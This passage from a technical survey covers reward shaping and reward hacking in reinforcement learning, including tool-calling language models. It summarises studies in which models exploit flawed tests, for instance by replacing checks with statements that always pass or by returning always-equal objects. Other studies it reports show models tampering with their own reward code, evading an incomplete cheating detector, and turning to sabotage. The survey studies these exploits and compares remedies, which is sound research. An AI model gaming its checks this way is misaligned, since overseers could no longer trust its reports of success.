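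The imitating agent won 71 percent of its test games, and 88 percent after PPO training, which is comparable to RAISocketAI. The whole process took about 72 GPU-days, against 70 for RAISocketAI. Most of the PPO training time went to the largest map, where PPO lowered the agent's win rate from 20 percent to 0 against CoacAI and from 40 percent to 5 against Mayari. Goodfriend suggests adding a penalty for drifting too far from the imitated policy.

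Work on Generals.io, an online strategy game, suggests that some agents can eventually do without shaping. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that first imitated expert players, then trained against its earlier versions with a potential-based shaping reward. The shaping reward was added because games were long and computing power was limited.

A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported an agent that reached superhuman play on the win-or-loss reward alone, in games averaging about 730 turns. The researchers also compared training with and without shaping, with four runs each on one GPU. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo rating points, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or about 63 percent, and the best unshaped run rated above two of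 the four shaped ones. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many frames, and the researchers expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further at that scale, though they did not run the comparison for that long.

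## Language models that search and call tools: partial rewards that are capped, gated or withdrawn

Developers use the same kinds of shaping reward to teach language models to call tools, which are programs such as search engines or weather services. The model writes a request between two markers in its text, a program runs the request and inserts the result, and the model continues writing. One response, including any tool results, is an episode. The model's input includes the transcript so far, so it needs no visited flag to show which searches it has already made.

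### Why the final answer is not enough

The base reward usually depends on the final answer, and an untrained model seldom gets it right. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions that combine several facts, such as who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded. They first measured how many attempts an existing model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, needed to answer each question correctly with a search engine. More than half of the questions in their main training set took over 20 attempts.

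Many such projects train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all give wrong answers, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. If two of them earn 1 for following the required format, their advantage is +1 and the others' is −1, so the model at least learns the format.

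### What a payment for each call encourages

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the developer adds 0.2 for searching. The table compares three ways of paying the 0.2.

| Response | Base reward only | 0.2 for every search | 0.2 for searching at least once | 0.2 for every search, if the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, one search | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
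| Correct, eight searches | 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, eight searches | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

If a model is paid for every search, a wrong answer after eight searches can earn more than a correct answer after one. Capping the payment at one search removes the gain from repetition, but a model that already knows the answer still earns more by making a search it doesn't need. Gating, which pays the bonus only if the answer is correct, removes the reward for searching when the answer is wrong, but the model still earns more by adding seven unnecessary searches to a correct answer. A payment for each call therefore needs both a cap and a gate.

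Shrinking the bonus helps less under GRPO than it would with a fixed reward scale. If all four responses to a hard question are wrong and one of them gets a bonus of 0.01 for an extra search, that response's advantage is about 1.73. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks along with the bonus. On questions where every response gets the same base reward, a linearly annealed bonus would likewise keep almost its full effect until it reached zero.

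### One search, then no payment

Song and colleagues capped their payment and then withdrew it. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, in two stages.

- In the first stage, on 350 questions, a response earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format. The answer did not count.
- In the second stage, on 8,148 questions, the search payment disappeared. The response earned a score for its answer and lost 2 if its format was wrong.

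The answer score was F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference answer is "James Madison" and the model answers "President James Madison", the F1 score is 4/5. A perfect answer in the wrong format earns an F1 score of 1 minus a format penalty of 2, for a total of −1, which is less than a wrong answer in the right format earns.

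The search reward works as a once-only bonus, and it is withdrawn as abruptly as the rewards change between stages in *HARL-A*. With 16 responses per question and one pass through the data, the first stage covers about 5,600 responses and the second about 130,000.

The model kept searching after the reward for searching ended. When Song and colleagues replaced the hardest questions in the second stage with easier ones, it searched less often, which suggests that it searched according to what the questions required. The Llama model still needed the first stage. When they skipped it, the model answered without ever searching, so the answer reward could sustain searching in that model but not start it. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the base reward was too rare to sustain the behavior the bonus had taught.

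Formatting always affected the reward, because the bonus for correct formatting became a penalty for errors. Song and colleagues also had to tighten the format rules during development because their models sometimes made up search results without sending a query.

The trained Llama model did better than other methods built on the same model. On HotpotQA, a test that resembles the training questions, a language model acting as judge accepted 74.6 percent of its answers, compared with 43.4 percent for the best alternative. On Bamboogle, which was not used in training, the figures were 54.4 and 48.4 percent. But the alternatives did not use this kind of training, so the comparison does not measure the effect of withdrawing the reward for searching. Song and colleagues report no run that kept this reward throughout or faded it gradually. They also plot the number of searches but do not count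 how many were unnecessary.

In their tests of the answer reward, the Qwen model trained with F1, which gives partial credit, produced answers containing the reference answer 60.6 percent of the time, averaged over three tests. With a reward of 1 for an exact match and −1 otherwise, the average fell to 39.7 percent. Rewarding any answer that contained the reference answer gave 59.5 percent, but the model learned to write long answers with irrelevant material around the correct words.

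### Shifting weight from format to correctness

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models to write the next tool call in a conversation, using 4,000 examples with reference calls. Correct format earns 1 and wrong format 0. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3:

correctness = 6 × (match score / highest possible score) − 3

The match score adds the overlap in tool names, the overlap in argument names and the number of correct argument values. The reference limits the total, so a model cannot raise its reward indefinitely by making more calls. Later projects that reuse the split between format and correctness include *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which trained a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters, and *SAW* (2026), which changes the weights of several rewards by training stage.

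Qian and colleagues expected a model to learn the format first and correct calls later, so they tested four ways of weighting the two rewards:

- The fixed version keeps format between 0 and 1 and correctness between −3 and 3.
- The equal version narrows correctness to between −1 and 1 throughout.
- The abrupt version uses the equal ranges for 30 steps, about a quarter of training. It then restores correctness to its full range and halves the format reward.
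- The smooth version starts with equal ranges and moves weight towards correctness a little at every step.

The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use.

| Model | Fixed | Equal | Abrupt | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 39.47% | 38.85% | 45.71% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 51.76% | 50.66% | 53.81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 42.47% | 41.33% | 46.85% |

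The abrupt change gave the worst result for all three models, and the smooth change beat fixed weights for two of them. Qian and colleagues conclude that abrupt shifts disrupt training. However, the two schedules also end with different weights, since only the abrupt one halves the format reward. The smooth schedule itself is also uncertain, because its printed formula starts the format reward at a range of −2 to 2, although that reward is defined as 0 or 1.

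Every schedule keeps some reward for formatting, the easier objective, so the experiment tests only partial annealing. It cannot show whether correct formatting would persist without that reward.

Qian and colleagues also tested a reward that rose with the length of the model's reasoning and was capped at a target length of 512. The models wrote more, but accuracy fell from 46.20 to 33.23 percent for the smallest model and from 52.98 to 48.89 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. It rose slightly for Llama. Raising the target gradually during training gave lower accuracy than no length reward on all three models. The cap prevented unlimited padding, but the models still earned reward for reasoning they did not need.

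### No credit for arguments to the wrong tool

The ToolRL reward adds up separate scores for the parts of a call, so a model can choose the wrong tool and still earn credit for its arguments. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by gating the credit for each part on the parts before it. A call earns 0.4 for the correct tool name, a further 0.3 if its argument names are also correct, and a further 0.3 if the values are correct too.

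If a user asks for Friday's weather in Paris and the reference call has two arguments, the city and the day, the highest possible match score in ToolRL is 4.

| Model's output | ToolRL correctness | MATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Reference call | 3 | 1 |
| Right tool, wrong day | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Wrong tool, both arguments right | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reference call, plus a call to another tool | 2.25 | 1 |
| Reference call, made twice | 3 | 1 |

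ToolRL's reward scores a call to the wrong tool no lower than a call with the wrong day, although the wrong tool cannot return the weather. The last two rows show that neither reward increases when the model makes extra calls. ToolRL deducts something for an unneeded call to a different tool but nothing for repeating the same call, while MATCH deducts nothing for either.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 4,000 examples and tested it on API-Bank, another benchmark of tool use. In the full system, which also selects training examples by difficulty, the gated reward scored 72.19 percent, against 65.33 percent for ToolRL's reward and 64.82 percent for a reward given only for fully correct calls. Without the selection method, the gated reward scored 66.67 percent and ToolRL's 64.32 percent, so much of the gated reward's advantage depended on how the examples were selected.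 The exact weights mattered less, as seven ways of dividing the reward among name, argument names and values all scored between 69.32 and 72.50 percent.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The gate in MATCH checks the tool name, but a correct call can still lead to a wrong answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent with four billion parameters that learned to behave well without answering well. Its reward combined five parts:

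F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid calls

Grounding measures how far the retrieved text supports the answer. The other three parts penalise the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed requests. Each part has its own weight.

At step 500, the agent averaged 26.8 percent exact matches on questions outside the training set. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure to about 88 percent, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. Around step 1,302, the agent's responses grew too long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again by step 1,416.

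Verma's explanation is that the agent could earn the behavioural rewards without answering correctly. He describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but his log for step 1,000 shows about one query per question, so the cost penalty may have discouraged the second search that many of these questions require.

For example, suppose the answer is always grounded, grounding adds 0.3 to the reward, and each search subtracts 0.05. One search leads to a correct answer 25 percent of the time. A second search raises this to 28 percent, and six more don't raise it further.

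| Habit | Answers correct | Behaviour total | Sum of all parts | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two searches | 28% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Eight searches | 28% | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The plain sum favours one search, although two give more correct answers. The gated sum uses Verma's repair, which multiplies the behavioural parts by a number that depends on the answer:

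reward = F1 + g × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid calls), where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so good behaviour adds to the reward only if the answer is at least partly right. In the example, the gate makes searching twice the better habit.

The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. Eight searches incur 0.30 more in penalties than two under the plain sum but only 0.06 more under the gated one, because the penalties apply only in the 28 percent of cases where the agent succeeds. On questions that the agent never answers correctly, useless searches go unpenalised. Gating only the grounding reward would avoid this, though the penalties could then discourage the agent from searching on its hardest questions. Verma adds that a gate works poorly if F1 is almost always zero,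 because the agent then gets no behavioural guidance.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploit, and that an agent without it survived but got worse during training. The evidence is thin, partly because he did not finish the tests that removed the grounding, cost and redundancy parts one at a time. A later gated version averaged 30.8 percent in one evaluation and 23.1 percent in another, both with 500 questions per dataset. That unexplained gap is slightly larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent that motivated the repair. In his published benchmark comparison, the gated agent averaged 28.2 percent, against 33.9 percent for Search-R1, an earlier agent with three billion parameters.

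### Unnecessary calls

None of these projects rewarded every call, so the padding in the first table is calculated rather than observed. Some did measure unnecessary calls. BFCL includes requests that none of the available tools can handle, for which the model should not call a tool. The table gives the share of these requests that each ToolRL model handled correctly.

| Model | Before training | Fixed | Abrupt | Smooth |
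|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.49% | 56.44% | 10.61% | 57.20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.01% | 84.85% | 76.42% | 88.82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.07% | 62.23% | 57.59% | 59.37% |

The smallest model lost much of its restraint during training, although the untrained model may have scored well on restraint mainly because it seldom produced a usable call. Among the schedules, the abrupt one did the most harm. The length reward did even more, and the smallest model scored 4.52 percent with it. Gating made little difference in the full MATCH system, where the gated reward scored 80.39 percent and ToolRL's reward scored 79.50 percent.

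An agent can also over-search when it gets no reward for searching. Verma trained one version with F1 as the only reward. It sent many redundant queries without improving its answers, and he stopped the run at around step 600. Song and colleagues also used no search penalty in their second stage, yet their models performed well. The projects used different models, algorithms and preparation, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

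A hard limit on calls is a simpler cap. Song and colleagues allowed at most eight searches per question. Verma found that his limit was too strict. When he raised it to four turns, accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 points.

Qian and colleagues also counted searches on Bamboogle, where their models had a search engine and only the final answer mattered. Before training, their Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 1.42 searches per question and answered 69.6 percent correctly. After training, it averaged 1.63 searches and answered 72.0 percent correctly. Another copy first learned by imitating 400 examples, after which it averaged 3.71 searches and answered only 28.8 percent correctly. After reinforcement learning with the ToolRL reward, that copy averaged 3.70 searches and answered 29.6 percent correctly.

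## Do exploit habits outlast the reward that taught them?

A designer who discovers a bonus loop halfway through an expensive training run can correct the reward and continue from the current policy. Whether the agent then gives up the loop depends on how it learns, and a case with two actions explains much of this. The agent chooses between the old exploit and the right action, which earns 1 more under the corrected reward. It takes the right action with probability p.

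A softmax policy keeps a number for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between the numbers matters:

θ = ln((1 − p)/p)

This difference measures the strength of the habit. It is 0 when the agent takes both actions equally often and 4.6 when it takes the right one 1 percent of the time. A small drop in θ raises the average reward by p(1 − p) times the size of the drop. A learner that follows this exact slope with a learning rate of 1 therefore weakens the habit at the speed

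dθ/dt = −p(1 − p)

The inverse of p(1 − p) is 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ). Integrating this from the starting value of θ down to 0 gives the time the agent needs to reach p = 0.5:

time = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)

| Starting p | Starting θ | Time to reach p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,017 |

The time a strong habit takes to fade, once it lowers the agent's reward, is roughly 1/p, where p is the probability that the agent tries the alternative. The alternative is often a sequence of moves. If the agent needs ten correct moves in a row to reach the goal and makes each with probability 0.5, it completes the sequence about once in 1,000 attempts, which slows the learning of all ten moves by a factor of about 1,000.

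How much reward the habit loses also matters. If the right action is better by only 0.1, all the times in the table are ten times as long. If it is no better at all, θ never changes. Suppose an agent circles a checkpoint three times before finishing a race with no discount and a generous time limit. It still earns the full base reward, so removing the checkpoint bonus gives it no incentive to stop circling.

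Real learners have a further problem because they work from samples. At p = 0.001, a batch of 100 decisions contains no right action about 90 percent of the time. Once the critic has adjusted to what the habit now earns, the agent learns almost nothing from such a batch.

### Early training in games and control

In the two-action case, the habit is a single number that training can always push back. In neural networks, early training may have other lasting effects. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues trained image classifiers first on altered data, for example with wrong labels, and then on the correct data. These classifiers fit the training images almost as well as classifiers trained only on correct data, but they did worse on new images. For reinforcement learning agents, whose data changes as the policy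 changes, Igl and colleagues proposed periodically copying the policy into a new network, which improved performance on new levels of several games.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a more severe case. They let an agent learning to control a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, trained it 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent did not recover. A new network learned well from data that a failed agent had collected, so the data did not cause the failure. To counter the problem, they reset part or all of the agent's network at intervals while keeping its replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, often to a higher level than before.

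Later work found a related problem in long training runs. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units prevented this.

None of these experiments removed a shaping reward, so applying their results to exploit habits is an inference. A reset could help with a very strong habit because it would return θ to about 0. However, the program must first recompute the old rewards in the replay buffer, or the new network will learn the same loop again. The copying method of Igl and colleagues would be a poor choice here because the new network would learn the exploit along with the rest of the old policy's behavior.

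The direct test would take an agent with an established bonus loop, delete the bonus, continue training, and compare the agent with a new one trained only on the corrected reward for the same number of steps. The game experiments in earlier sections did not run this test. Forbes and colleagues removed a bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, but they observed a loss of skill. Bansal and colleagues never removed the dense reward from their wrestlers with permanent shaping.

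Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested part of this question on four tasks whose rewards invite exploitation. In one, a traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of traffic, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that other vehicles could not join the motorway. Their method compares the exploiting agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, learns a correction to the reward from simulated human preferences between the two, and trains a policy on the corrected reward. After several rounds of this, the final policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks.

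New policies trained on the repaired reward from different random seeds also did well, so the reward no longer led to the exploit. Much longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic task and a pandemic task, but performance eventually fell in a task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient. The fall looks like the result of a remaining flaw in the reward, since the policies had trained on the repaired version. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared ways of repairing the reward, so their results do not show how much an agent's old habits would slow it down.

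### A language model switched to the true reward

The clearest before-and-after figures come from language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to solve programming problems. The model's reward was the share of tests its program passed, but the test code had three loopholes. One let the program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The researchers measured real success with a separate, complete set of tests, and counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

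Hacking took hold around step 164. At about step 180, when 40 percent of solutions were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy on a different reward. In the copy that received the true reward, hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent. The share of solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49 percent.

The habit was not yet very strong when the reward changed, since the model was still trying something else 60 percent of the time. In the two-action calculation, the habit takes about 19 units of time to fall from 40 to 6 percent. From 99 percent, it would take about 129. The experiment therefore shows fast recovery from a weak habit, but not what would happen to a stronger one.

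After 80 steps on the true reward, one copy of the model went back to training on the flawed tests. Its hacking rate reached 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the model's understanding of the loopholes, which remained after it stopped using them under the true reward. They regularly showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. It answered all three questions well in about 74 percent of cases before the switch to the true reward and about 73 percent afterward.

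The speed-up may also have a simpler explanation. The model was still hacking 3 percent of the time when the flawed tests returned, and a rare behaviour grows faster the more often the agent tries it. In the two-action calculation, going from 3 to 25 percent takes about 34 units, compared with about 255 when starting from 0.4 percent. If the untrained model hacked in 0.4 percent of its attempts, the difference in starting rates alone would account for the speed-up. A useful control would be to train a model for just as long on the true reward alone and only then give it the flawed tests.

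Another copy trained on random rewards, and its score for explaining the loopholes fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 within 70 steps. This contrast fits the idea that a correct reward puts no pressure on knowledge that does no harm. But random rewards may have made the model worse at analysing code in general, which would lower the same score.

### When the corrected reward still pays for an exploit

An agent may keep exploiting its reward after a repair because the designer closed one loophole and left others open, not because of habit. Beigi and colleagues tested this by closing two of the three loopholes in the test code and continuing training from the same step-180 model. Within 60 steps, the model was exploiting the remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of its solutions, depending on which one was open. Similarly, in a game with several milestone bonuses, an agent might move from a bonus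 that the designer has capped to one it can still collect repeatedly.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar result with a reward model, a neural network that scores responses in place of human judges. The researchers trained a new reward model using examples of exploits from one training run, then trained a language model on it. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. Scores on an outside test rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits differed from those in the first run, so the language model had mainly found new flaws rather than kept old habits.

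A patch can also miss the cause of an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated rule systems, including rules on drug patents and credit cards, that gain new constraints as models find loopholes. In these simulations, models trained for 100 rounds often kept the same exploit and adapted it to the wording of each patch. The paper concludes that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function itself.

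An exploit can also come back without any change in the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small language models could earn reward either by solving programming problems or by rewriting the function that tested their answers. They first tried rewriting the tests, but their replacements still contained checks that their own programs failed. They then switched to solving the problems. When this earned too little, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. A designer who watched only the middle of training might have thought the models had given up the exploit.

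Developers often fix exploits during a run and move on. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, models copied leaked reference solutions in 12.33 percent of their attempts at a set of programming tasks. Attempts that copied a solution made up 42.84 percent of those that earned any reward. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files. More than half of the rewarded attempts had not used the leaks, so the models already had other ways to earn reward when the exploit stopped working.

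### Situations that the later training does not reach

A corrected reward changes behaviour mainly in the situations where the agent receives it. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. The early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics. The models then faced a new task in which they could rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, and they did so in well under 1 percent of attempts. Retraining a model not to exploit the early tasks made this tampering less frequent but did not eliminate it.

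In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about exploits and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could exploit. It learned the exploits and also began to behave badly on unrelated tasks, including attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent with tools. A more varied set of safety prompts worked better. This later training targeted general conduct rather than repeating the programming tasks with a corrected reward, so it tests how far a remedy spreads, not how quickly a habit fades where the reward applies.

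The reverse experiment had a similar result. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained models to follow a set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation, and then trained them on programming tasks that rewarded gaming. The same tasks raised the hacking rate of a model trained without the rules from 3 to 38 percent on one programming benchmark, and the models with the rules also learned to hack. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting certain phrases, the models with the rules still hacked less often than the model without them.

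The good habit survived in the setting least like the new training, as the bad behaviour did in Anthropic's experiment. In two-action terms, each kind of situation has its own θ to the extent that the network treats it separately. An agent can't try the alternative in a situation it never meets during the later training. For example, a maze agent that learned to loop near locked doors may keep doing so if the designer retrains it only on mazes without doors.

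Khursheed and colleagues also tried reminding a model of rules it had stopped following. After training that rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, they put the rules back in its instructions, but its rate of harmful answers stayed far above the earlier level.

### Dropping the incentive or punishing the habit

If a habit loses little reward under the corrected reward function, a designer can add a penalty for it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with three others, starting from a language model that had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model. The language model wrote needlessly long answers and refused harmless requests, because both had tended to score well.

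They first trained a new network to reproduce the reward behind the model's behaviour, then split that network's score into parts. Parts that were unusually high on known examples of exploitation formed the "hacking" score, and the rest formed the "clean" score. Each remedy then continued from the exploiting model:

- Clean reward: train on the clean score alone.
- Penalty: train on the clean score minus a multiple of the hacking score.
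- Constraint: train on the clean score while holding the average hacking score below a limit. The strength of the penalty rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it does not.
- Distillation: generate 16 answers to each prompt, keep the one with the best penalised score if its hacking score is low, and train the model to imitate the answers that remain.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Answers both longer and worse than an alternative | True quality score |
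|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting model | 23.4% | 42% | 3.52 |
| Clean reward | 10.8% | 21% | 4.21 |
| Penalty | 8.2% | 16% | 4.38 |
| Constraint | 8.8% | 15% | 4.35 |
| Distillation | 11.5% | 24% | 4.12 |

Removing the incentive halved both habits, and the penalty and constraint reduced them further. Distillation did slightly worse than the clean reward but used roughly 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others. With all four methods, the model still refused about 90 percent of harmful requests.

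It is unclear how much of the remaining 10.8 percent under the clean reward is habit. Beigi and colleagues did not train a new model on the clean score, so there is no figure for a model that never learned to exploit. Their training also included a term that kept each repaired model close to the exploiting one, which helps preserve both useful skills and the habit. If the split between clean and hacking scores was imperfect, the clean score may still have rewarded some refusals.

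Penalties also depend on detecting the exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models solve arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by changing the code that checks their answers. The researchers started with a model that had learned some cheating from its training examples. When they applied a fixed penalty for each detected hack, hacking stayed below 20 percent and the rate of real solutions recovered and kept improving.

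Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzles with a weaker detector. The detector recognised cheating only when the model replaced the checking code with a test that always passes. Under the penalty, the model stopped doing this completely but learned to delete the rule that each number may appear only once, which it did in about 26 percent of attempts. A designer relying on the detector would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

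### How far this evidence applies to shaping rewards

Most of the exploits in these language-model experiments came from a faulty measure of success, not from an extra reward added to a correct one. A shaping reward is a separate term, so the designer can delete it and be left with the base reward. A flawed test or reward model has to be corrected instead, and the designer may miss some of its flaws. An exploit that persists after such a correction may still be earning reward, so it is weaker evidence of habit than one that persists after the designer deletes a shaping term.

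Agents in games with sparse rewards probably wouldn't recover as quickly. The programming model began with skills from its earlier training, so it could often earn the true reward from the first step after the switch. A game agent that has only ever circled a checkpoint may be unable to earn it.

GRPO's scaling of advantages also helps the language models. If 15 responses to a problem fail and one succeeds, the success gets an advantage of about 3.9, although its reward is only 1. A rare honest answer therefore counts for more than in the two-action calculation, but the model still learns nothing from a group with no honest success.

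The fast return of hacking is more likely to apply. Designers sometimes bring shaping rewards back, as Goodfriend did when he trained separate versions of his microRTS agent for particular maps. An agent with a suppressed exploit could resume it much sooner than a new agent would discover it. The coverage problem should also apply, since it doesn't depend on language.

### Remedies for a surviving habit

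The two-action calculation can compare some of the remedies. In the table, when the designer corrects the reward, the agent takes the right action once in 1,000 tries, and the right action is better by 1.

| Change made along with the correction | Time to reach p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,013 |
| Penalty of 4 for the old exploit | 203 |
| Halving θ once, so that the agent acts more randomly | 38 |
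| Returning to a checkpoint where p was 0.1 | 13 |
| Resetting the policy to even odds | 0 |

These times leave out everything else that the agent has to relearn, which is often the larger cost.

Added randomness works well in this example because it raises p from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent. Designers usually add it through entropy regularisation, which, with a weight of c, adds cθ to the advantage of the right action. At a typical weight of 0.01 and θ = 6.9, this adds only 0.07, so a designer may have to raise the weight a lot for a while. But if a habit doesn't reduce the base reward, this small push may be the only one toward the right action. Randomness also affects every other action, so a walking robot may fall over before it has a chance to try a better route.

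Resetting the network is a stronger form of the same remedy. It suits agents with a replay buffer, which can relearn useful skills from stored experience once the program has recomputed the rewards. PPO has no replay buffer, so a full reset means starting training again. Resetting only the last layers keeps some of what the network has learned about the environment, but it may also keep part of the habit.

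An earlier checkpoint may preserve the skills that the agent learned before it found the exploit. A wrestler, for example, might be restored to a point where it could already stand but had not yet learned to wait in the middle of the ring. Choosing the checkpoint by its hacking rate can be misleading. In the programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model's ability to explain the loopholes rose about 40 steps before hacking took hold, and some checkpoints with hacking rates below 5 percent reached 37 percent within 20 steps of further training on the flawed tests. Only a complete correction to the reward would prevent that rise, so a designer who doubts the correction should go back further than the hacking rate suggests.

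A penalty is easy to add and lets the agent keep its other skills. It suits an exploit that a program can recognise reliably, such as entering the same checkpoint twice. If the detector is incomplete, the agent may switch to a version of the exploit that the detector misses, as the arithmetic puzzles showed. The penalty is also a new shaping reward and can itself distort behaviour. For example, an agent with a large penalty for re-entering a checkpoint may avoid a good route that passes through it twice. The designer can anneal the penalty once the habit seems to have gone, but any remaining trace could grow back if the exploit still earns reward.

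Ward and colleagues also tested a method that a designer has to set up before training. It confines learning from flagged exploits to a set of added neurons. Deleting those neurons after training brought hacking in the arithmetic puzzles close to zero, including the kinds the detector could not flag.

Training a new agent from scratch on the corrected reward avoids carrying over the old habit, provided that the starting model has not already learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, filtering the cheating examples out of the model's initial training data kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model reached a real success rate of about 0.78. Starting again is often practical for a small simulated robot but rarely for a large language model. When it is impractical at full scale, training a smaller new agent can show whether the corrected reward still teaches the exploit.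 If the new agent learns it too, the reward needs more work, but if only the old agent keeps it, the exploit is a habit left over from earlier training.
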